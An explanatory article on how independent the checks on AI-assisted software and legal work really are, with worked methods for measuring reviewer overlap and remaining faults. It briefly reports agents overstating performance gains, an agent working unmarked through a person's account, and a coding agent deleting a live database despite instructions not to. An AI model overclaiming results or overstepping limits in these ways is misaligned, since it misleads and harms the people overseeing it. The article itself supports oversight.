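A company can also base approval rights on experience. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that after a series of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

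This ensures separation for the engineers it covers, and it probably improves competence too. A senior engineer may recognise a dangerous change that a junior one would accept, and a junior engineer has little power to pressure them into approving it. But senior engineers can share a company's mistaken beliefs, perhaps because they taught those beliefs to others. If the shop's most senior developer said in the briefing that the refund period starts at purchase, their sign-off would give no protection against that error.

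As reported, the rule doesn't cover senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes. It also works only if people know which changes are AI-assisted. At Bashi AI, the transcripts covered 342 of the pull requests that Manji's account had opened without an agent marker, and an agent had opened at least 330 of them. A junior engineer who forgets to mention the agent, or doesn't want to wait for a senior colleague, may bypass the rule without anyone noticing.

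### What "human-approved" means in public projects

Larger datasets also show only which accounts did what, not who made a decision. Chung and Hassan sorted 29,585 completed pull requests from the AIDev dataset by who started the work and who approved it. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests made with Copilot, Cursor and Devin, while people started more than 95% of those made with tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. People approved nearly all merged changes, regardless of who started the work.

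The "initiator" is only the account that made the first recorded change to the code. If an agent works through a person's account, the agent's work appears to be that person's, as happened at Bashi AI. The "approver" is whoever merged the pull request, even without a formal review. A developer who asks an agent for a change and merges it alone therefore counts as the human approver.

This explains how people can approve over 99% of merged changes even though, by Gao and colleagues' count, most merged changes that people submit with an agent's help get no response from anyone else. The person who approves a change is often the only person involved.

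Chung and Hassan also examined the 54 merges by automated accounts. In 33, a person had reviewed the change before the automation merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person may have set up the project to merge anything that passed its tests, or an agent may have acted alone, and the logs don't show which.

The paper's figures on review need similar care, because Chung and Hassan count a pull request as entering the review phase as soon as someone requests a review, even if nobody has yet done one. About 90% of Copilot's pull requests entered this phase, compared with roughly half of Cursor's and Devin's. Copilot's agent requests a review from the person who gave it the task, which could account for much of the difference.

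### Do accepted changes deliver what they promise?

Testing the accepted work is another way to judge an acceptance. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 changes by coding agents, all meant to make software faster or less wasteful. Such changes suit this kind of test because their claimed benefit can be measured.

The researchers reran 30 merged changes. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for delivering the improvement, and three improved the software by less than the agent had claimed. The other nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover.

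In one documented change, the agent Devin said it had cut a calculation in the scheduling software Cal.com from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit in the accompanying test, a second approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin had opened it. Neither maintainer reported repeating the measurement, so their approval is good evidence that they accepted the change but weak evidence that the calculation became as fast as Devin said.

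Acceptance does seem to carry some information. When Qi and colleagues ran 23 rejected changes, only six did what the agent had claimed, a much lower share than among merged changes. But they chose and tested the two groups differently, so the gap may not reflect the maintainers' judgement. Some of the merged changes may also have had no second reader.

Maintainers may have relied partly on an agent's reputation, since the share of changes they accepted rose from about a third to 70% as an agent built up a record of accepted work in the same project. Trusting an agent that has done well before is reasonable, but past acceptances are a poor guide if nobody measured those changes either. The researchers found no sign that changes with tests were more likely to be accepted than changes without them.

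### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act has an unusually direct rule on second checks. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera with a database to find out who someone is. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone.

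Under a broad exception, the two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm, so the protection depends heavily on how governments use the exception.

The rule isn't yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the category that includes remote biometric identification.

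Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a match separately, and both must have the necessary competence and the authority to refuse. The word "separately" suggests independence, since two people who just confirm each other's verdict haven't verified the match separately. However, the article doesn't say that the second person must decide before learning what the first one thought.

The Act's explanatory recital 73 adds that the two people may come from the same organisation, and that one of them may be the person who operates the identification system. That operator is similar to a prompter, since they may have chosen the photograph and the database to search. The law therefore lets the operator be one of the two checkers but not the only one. GitHub is stricter, because it doesn't count the requester's approval at all.

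Both people will also see the same two faces, so a close lookalike who fools one may well fool the other. To catch such a false match, the second person would need other evidence, such as proof of where the suspect was at the time.

According to the same recital, it can be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. That makes the rule easier to follow, but an auditor could face the same problem as at Bashi AI, with two names in a log and no way to tell what either person examined.

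### A second clerk for the judge

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors, including quotations that didn't appear in the sources. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, each judge said that a member of his staff had used an AI system to help prepare the draft, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review.

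Wingate's letter describes two new rules. A second law clerk must independently review every draft before it reaches the judge, and staff must print the cited cases and attach them to the final draft.

The first rule ensures separation. It could also provide a good deal of independence if the second clerk starts from the case file and not from the first clerk's explanation. The letter calls the review independent, but the rule doesn't prevent the clerks from discussing the draft first. The printed cases may be the more valuable measure, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, and a clerk with the real text can check a quotation against it word for word, whatever the author of the draft believed.

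The judges said the drafts had not gone through the existing review, so neither rule would necessarily have prevented the original errors. An additional reviewer helps only if the court can't issue an order without that person's approval. A judge is accountable for an order regardless of who drafted it.

### Two law firms and no check

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a federal court in California, several people handled a text and none of them checked it. A lawyer at one of the plaintiff's two law firms used AI tools to outline a brief, and the outline contained invented citations. The lawyer sent it to colleagues at the other firm, who worked its contents into the brief and filed it.

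In a May 2025 order, the special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, wrote that nobody at either firm had checked the citations. He found that about nine of the 27 in the brief were wrong in some way and at least two of the cases didn't exist. When he asked about those two, the lawyers filed a corrected version that still contained other AI-generated errors. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

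The lawyers who wrote the brief worked for a different firm from those who had prompted the AI. Judged by names and organisations, this was more separation than most software teams have. It gave no protection because the firm writing the brief relied on the outline as research instead of reviewing it. Its lawyers apparently didn't know that part of the outline came from an AI system, but they needed to check the citations either way.

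No rule required one firm to review the other's work. Under the general rule in US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it after a reasonable inquiry. This makes the signer accountable, so the firms could be penalised afterwards. The special master found the false cases himself. He said the brief had almost persuaded him, and he looked up the cases because he wanted to read more.

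## How to test which checks in a pipeline are independent

A team can find many gaps in its checks by making a table, before it measures anything. Suppose the shop has become more careful since the refund rule went live. The agent still writes tests, and an AI reviewer now also reads each change, using the same model in a new conversation. The developer then reads the code, and the colleague approves the change from its summary. The pull request now shows four signs that the change is sound.

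To find out what those four signs are worth, the shop can take these steps:

1. List every check that can stop a change.
2. Record what each check shares with the prompter and the generator: the person, the model, the context, the specification and control of the result.
3. List the types of fault that matter and mark which checks could catch each one.
4. Measure the pairs that the shop relies on most.

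The list should describe what actually happens, which may differ from the written policy. For example, Manji mentions a test at Bashi AI that checked database access rules only after a change had been merged, so it could report a fault but not keep it out of the shared code.

| Check | Who or what carries it out | What it starts from | What it compares the code with | Who can change or overrule the result |
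|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's tests | The generator | The whole conversation | The agent's reading of the request | The agent |
| AI review | The generator's model, in a new conversation | The request, the standing instructions and the code | The request and the standing instructions | The developer, who can dismiss its comments |
| Developer's review | The prompter | The whole conversation | What the developer meant | The developer |
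| Colleague's approval | A different person | The agent's summary | Their idea of a sensible refund rule | The colleague |

The next table marks what each check could catch.

| Fault | Agent's tests | AI review | Developer's review | Colleague's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code allows 13 days instead of 30 | Likely | Likely | Likely | Only if the summary gives the number |
| The code uses the server's time zone | No, because the agent made the same assumption in the tests | Possible | Possible | No |
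| The code counts from purchase instead of delivery | No | No | No | No |
| Refunds go to the developer's bank account | No | Possible, but the developer can dismiss the comment | No | Only if the summary mentions it |

None of the four checks would catch the wrong start date. The tests, the AI reviewer and the developer all rely on the developer's request or the belief behind it for the date, and the colleague never looks it up. A fifth check based on the request would miss the error too. It would take less work to change what an existing check compares the work against, for instance by giving the AI reviewer the published terms.

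Measurement is useful where the table's entry is "likely" or "possible". It is unnecessary for a wrong start date, because the table already shows how often these checks miss one. The generator and the four checks form ten pairs, and few teams could measure them all. The shop might start with the generator and the AI reviewer, because it relies on that reviewer to catch faults like the time-zone error whenever the developer is in a hurry.

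### Estimating the coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes a protocol for measuring such a generator-reviewer pair. The team assembles a "probe set" of work whose faults it already knows. Some of the faults are the generator's own, and others, called seeded faults, come from elsewhere. The reviewer examines the set, and the coincident-failure ratio is its miss rate on the generator's faults divided by its miss rate on the seeded ones.

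The set also includes similar pieces of work without faults. If every piece had a fault, a reviewer that objected to everything would look excellent because it would miss none.

Suppose the shop tests its AI reviewer on 50 of the agent's own faults and 50 seeded ones. The reviewer misses 17 of the agent's faults (34%) and 4 of the seeded ones (8%), so the ratio is 34 / 8, or 4.25. Ghanem asks for a confidence interval but doesn't prescribe a formula. The usual method for a ratio of two proportions works with its logarithm, whose standard error here is

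√(1/17 − 1/50 + 1/4 − 1/50) ≈ 0.52

Dividing and multiplying 4.25 by e^(1.96 × 0.52), or about 2.8, gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 12.

The whole interval lies above 1, so the test shows dependence, provided that the two sets of faults were equally hard to find. It doesn't show how strong the dependence is. At 1.5 the reviewer would be only somewhat worse at finding the agent's faults than at finding others, while at 12 it would be far worse.

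Most of the uncertainty comes from the four missed seeded faults, because a few more or fewer would change the ratio a lot. If the shop used 200 seeded faults and the reviewer missed 16, the interval would narrow to between 2.3 and 7.8. Using 200 of the agent's own faults instead, with 68 missed, would hardly help (1.6 to 11). Seeded faults are also usually easier to obtain.

The shop also learns that the reviewer misses about a third of the agent's faults, with an interval of roughly 22% to 48%. The ratio helps to explain why. If the reviewer misses a third of all faults, whatever their source, it is weak and the shop should look for a better one. If it misses a third of the agent's faults but only 8% of faults from other sources, the shop could keep it and add a reviewer with different weaknesses.

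A single ratio can also hide large differences between types of fault. The same 100 results might break down as follows.

| Type of fault | Agent's own faults missed | Seeded faults missed | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding slips | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 | 0.2 to 4.6 |
| Rules about dates and times | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 14 | 2 to 97 |
| All | 17 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 4.25 | 1.5 to 12 |

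For this reason Ghanem wants a separate ratio for each type. In this example, the shop would know it has to do something about dates and times, but would need many more faults to say how bad the problem is.

The hardest part may be finding 50 of the agent's own faults. The shop can't take them from the reviewer's reports, which contain only the faults the reviewer caught. It could use faults that customers reported later, or ask an expert to examine a batch of the agent's work. If 5% of the agent's outputs are faulty, the expert would have to check about 1,000 outputs to find 50. A quicker way is to give the agent old tasks whose right results the shop already knows. Whichever source it uses, the set will be missing faults that nobody has noticed, so the test can't measure a blind spot that everyone shares.

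Ghanem's protocol is only a proposal. His paper reports no experiment and gives no ratio for any actual pair of AI systems. He leaves it to the person accountable for the system to decide what ratio is acceptable. He also warns that someone who knows the probe set can tailor an attack to get past it, so the team should keep the set confidential and replace it regularly.

### Seeded faults that are too easy

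Suppose the seeded faults are reversed comparisons and misspelt names, while the agent's own faults are subtle misunderstandings of the refund terms. Every reviewer will then miss more of the agent's faults than of the seeded ones. Even a reviewer with no special tendency to share the agent's mistakes could miss 17 of the agent's faults and 4 of the seeded ones, and the ratio would still be 4.25.

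Software testers have known for decades that artificial faults can be a poor stand-in for real ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces fault seeding to Mills, who proposed in 1972 that artificial faults be inserted into a program before testing. If the testers found 80% of the artificial faults, they had presumably found about 80% of the real ones too, and could estimate how many remained. Musa and colleagues later objected that artificial faults are much easier to find than real ones. In Mills's method, easy seeds make a program seem to have fewer remaining faults than it does. In Ghanem's method, they make a reviewer seem more dependent on the generator than it is, while seeds that are too hard can hide a real dependence.

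Real faults by other authors make better seeds. The shop could use its own programmers' old bugs, or faults that another company's model made on the same tasks. It should match them to the agent's faults by type, size of the change and the part of the program they affect.

The shop can also test how well the two sets of faults match by giving both to several people who had nothing to do with the agent's work. If they miss 30% of the agent's faults and 10% of the seeded ones, the agent's faults are about three times as likely to get past reviewers in general. Dividing 4.25 by 3 gives about 1.4, a better estimate of what the AI reviewer shares with the agent in particular. With small samples, that estimate would be very uncertain too.

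Seeded faults can test people as well. The colleague would know that the shop sometimes plants faults, but not when, and the shop would have to make sure no planted fault could go live. Ghanem recommends doing this regularly, partly because occasional faults keep reviewers alert.

He also suggests comparing how often a reviewer objects with how often the machine is known to be wrong, which requires no seeding. He says someone who never overrules a machine that sometimes errs "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". If 5% of the shop's changes are faulty and the colleague catches 60% of those, the chance of the colleague reviewing 100 changes in a row without raising a justified objection is about 5%.

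### Removing one check at a time

A ratio describes one pair of checks, but a team with several checks also wants to know what it would lose by dropping one. To find out, the team can run every check on the same changes and count the faults that only one check caught. Each check has to run on the original version. If the developer corrects the code after the tests fail, the AI reviewer can't find that fault, and it is counted as one that only the tests caught, even if the reviewer would have caught it too.

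Suppose the shop does this with 40 known faults, after giving the colleague the published terms to work from.

| Check | Faults caught, out of 40 | Faults that no other check caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's tests | 23 | 1 |
| AI review | 27 | 2 |
| Developer's review | 22 | 1 |
| Colleague's review, starting from the terms | 9 | 5 |

The colleague catches the fewest faults, but the shop would lose the most by dropping the colleague's review. Likewise, in the earlier comparison of AI reviewers, the weaker one was the better choice for a second check.

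A team that plans to remove several checks should count the faults that would escape if all of them were removed, because adding up the figures in the last column can understate the loss. If the shop dropped only the tests, one more fault would escape, and if it dropped only the AI review, two more would. If it dropped both, seven more would escape, because both checks caught another four faults that no other check caught.

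The counts also give every fault the same weight, though one fault that sends refunds to the wrong people may matter more than five misaligned buttons. With numbers this small, the difference between one unique catch and two is probably luck.

### Estimating how many faults remain

In the last example, six faults got past all four checks. The shop knew about them only because it had started with known faults. In ordinary work, a team has to estimate how many it missed, and one method for this comes from biology.

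Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then later catch a second batch and count the marked ones. The more marked fish they find in the second batch, the smaller the population probably is. In a review, a fault counts as marked when one reviewer finds it and as recaptured when another reviewer finds it independently.

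Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the faults, the total is 15 / 0.6, or 25. The general formula is

estimated total = (faults found by the first × faults found by the second) / faults found by both

which gives 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together the reviewers found 23 different faults, so about two should remain. The same records serve the removal test, since eight faults were found only by the first reviewer and three only by the second.

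The formula assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a fault the first one missed as a fault the first one found. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose the work contains ten more faults that neither reviewer could find, because neither has read the published terms. The counts are still 20, 15 and 12, and the estimate is still 25, but there are 35 faults, and 12 of them remain undetected. Under the formula, a large overlap counts as evidence of a thorough search, but it may only mean that the two reviewers notice the same things.

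The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on dates, they will find few faults in common even if together they find nearly every fault.

### How accurate the estimates have been

According to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, capture-recapture came to software inspection in 1992. An inspection is a formal review in which several people search a document or piece of code for faults. Most of the research they reviewed tested the formulas, and they concluded that the field still needed practical experience.

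Briand and colleagues tested the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The inspectors had read eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known faults. The researchers combined the individual results into every possible team of two to six inspectors, then compared the method's estimates with the known number of faults.

Most of the estimates were too low. The researchers wanted a typical error of no more than 20% and no extreme overestimates, and no formula achieved this with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best formula's median estimate was 27% below the true total. Some other formulas were closer on average but occasionally very wrong, and one estimate for a team of three was fifteen times the true number.

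Few teams have four reviewers for a change. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated 48,000 inspections by two people of a document with 30 faults in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. They varied how good the inspectors were and how much the faults differed in difficulty. They preferred Chapman's version of the formula, which adjusts for small numbers and still gives an answer when the reviewers find no faults in common. In the example with 20, 15 and 12 faults, it gives an estimate of 24.8 faults in total.

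They also argue that a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose an organisation wants its inspections to find at least 57% of faults, the average in a literature review they cite. Two inspectors find 20 of 30 faults, and the formula gives an estimated total of 24. That estimate is 20% too low, but the inspectors exceeded the target whether the total is 24 or 30, so the organisation is right not to repeat the inspection. Chapman's formula led to better decisions of this kind overall than the common practice of never inspecting anything twice.

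The simulation also shows that the formula can underestimate the total number of faults when many are hard to find. With two capable inspectors and 30 easy faults, the median error was zero. When 20 of the 30 faults were hard to find, the estimate for the same inspectors was 53% too low. On average they would have found about 12 faults, and the formula would have put the total at about 14, so they would have concluded that they were nearly finished.

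Both studies relied on faults that the researchers knew about or had simulated. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) used two inspections of requirements documents that students had written for real projects. The estimates of the number of defects were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

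The estimate is therefore best treated as a warning. If the estimate of remaining faults is high, the team should probably look again, unless the reviewers had divided the work between them. A low estimate is weak evidence of quality, particularly when both reviewers are AI systems running on the same model.

Capture-recapture assumes that reviewers miss faults independently, so it can't test whether they do. A team can use its review records to test this later, when more of the missed faults are known. Suppose the ten hidden faults are found after release, bringing the shop's total to 33. The first reviewer missed 13 of the 33 and the second missed 18. If their misses were independent, they would have missed about seven of the same faults (13 × 18 / 33). They in fact shared ten, 1.4 times as many. A team that records who found what can calculate this for its own reviewers without a special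 experiment.

### Where independence is worth insisting on

No team can test every pair of checks or find an independent reviewer for every change. Ghanem considers five properties of an action to decide how much freedom an AI system should have. Three are particularly useful for choosing a check: how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether an oracle independent of the AI system exists.

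He considers reversibility the most important, because it "converts an error into a cost". In a 2025 incident he describes, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite being told not to make any changes, and the company recovered the data from a saved copy.

A mistake that the shop could undo may still do lasting harm if nobody notices it. The developer could correct the start date in minutes, but the error could remain for months because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may give up and shop elsewhere. So reversibility is a reason for a lighter check only if something other than that check would reveal the mistake.

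Applied to the shop, the three properties might lead to the following choices.

| Change | Harm if it is wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Outside oracle | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a help page about parcel sizes | Small | Yes, in minutes | The carrier's published limits | The prompter's own review |
| A faster product search | Moderate | Yes, and customers would soon complain | The results of the old search | An automatic comparison of old and new results |
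| The refund rule | Moderate, but repeated with every customer | The code, yes; lost customers, perhaps not | The published terms | A reviewer who starts from the terms, possibly an AI system |
| Automatic deletion of old customer records | Serious | No | Only laws and policies that someone has to interpret | A competent second person, every time |

An independent reviewer matters most in the last row, where the harm is serious, the shop can't undo it and no document settles the question by itself. Ghanem would let the machine advise there but leave the decision to a person. Where a good outside oracle exists, it matters less who does the checking, as long as the shop requires a comparison with it.

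These criteria concern honest mistakes. If a change could let someone steal, the shop needs a second person to review it even when an oracle is available, because a dishonest developer can ignore the oracle.

### A second reviewer or a sample

Suppose the shop merges 1,000 changes a month and 50 of them contain a fault that its other checks missed. A careful second review takes half an hour per change and catches 60% of those faults. Reviewing every change would take 500 hours a month and catch 30 faults, or one for about every 17 hours of work. The second review is worthwhile if the average fault does more damage than 17 hours of work costs.

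That figure depends on the reviewer's independence. If the second reviewer shares many of the first one's blind spots and catches only 20% of the remaining faults, each catch takes 50 hours. Additional reviewers also tend to add less. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a controlled experiment in which two inspectors found significantly more faults than one, but four found hardly more than two did.

Suppose the shop has only 100 hours a month for second reviews. It could spend six minutes on every change or half an hour on 200 of them. Ghanem hypothesizes that, when there are many changes, auditing a sample will catch more faults than approving each one, because people who have to approve too much stop looking properly.

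The prediction seems to hold only under certain conditions. A random sample of 200 changes would contain about ten of the 50 faults, and the reviewer would catch six of them, or 12% of the total. Six-minute reviews of every change would do better if they caught more than 12% of the faults. Reviewing a sample works much better if the shop can tell which changes are risky. If the 200 riskiest changes contained 30 of the faults, careful review would catch 18, or 36% of the total.

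The shop can estimate how many faults get through overall from a random sample, but not from the risky changes alone. If a reviewer known to catch 60% of faults examines 100 random changes and finds three faulty ones, the best estimate is that 5% of all changes are faulty. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1% to 14%. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops a method for estimating a fault rate when inspectors miss some faults. The method uses results from several items and doesn't need a record of which faults two inspectors both found. Capture-recapture needs that record, but the extra information should make its estimates more precise.

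Sampling can also prevent faults outside the sample if the shop corrects the cause of the faults it finds. After finding one time-zone error, it could search the rest of its code for others and add a test with a Californian customer. Sampling doesn't work for changes like deleting customer records, because a 10% sample would leave 90% of them unchecked and the shop couldn't repair the damage. The shop could therefore have a second person review every change of that kind, spend most of the remaining hours on other risky changes, and keep a small random sample to check whether it judges risk correctly.

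### A team of one

Someone who runs the shop alone has to both prompt the agent and review its output, but can still set the standard for that review independently of the output. Before asking the agent for the refund rule, the owner could work out the return dates for a few orders from the published terms, as the colleague did in the staged review, and later run those orders through the finished code. This would expose the wrong start date even if the owner firmly believed it was right.

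An AI system can help if the owner gives it the terms and the code, but not the original request, and asks it to list every difference between the terms and the code. It should preferably run on a different model from the agent. The owner will be tempted to dismiss a reported difference as the AI's mistake, so a useful rule is to dismiss one only after rereading the relevant sentence in the terms.

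The owner can also measure how well they review. A script could pick some old changes at random, insert known faults into copies of half of them and keep the answers hidden until the owner has reviewed them all. If the owner planted the faults themselves, the test wouldn't be fair, because they would remember where the faults were.

For a change that could do serious and permanent harm, the owner may have to pay someone outside the business for an hour of their time. If that isn't possible, the owner can make the change less dangerous. For example, instead of deleting old customer records immediately, the code could move them to a locked archive and delete them a month later, if the law allows it. That gives the owner a month to notice a mistake, though someone or something still has to bring it to their attention.
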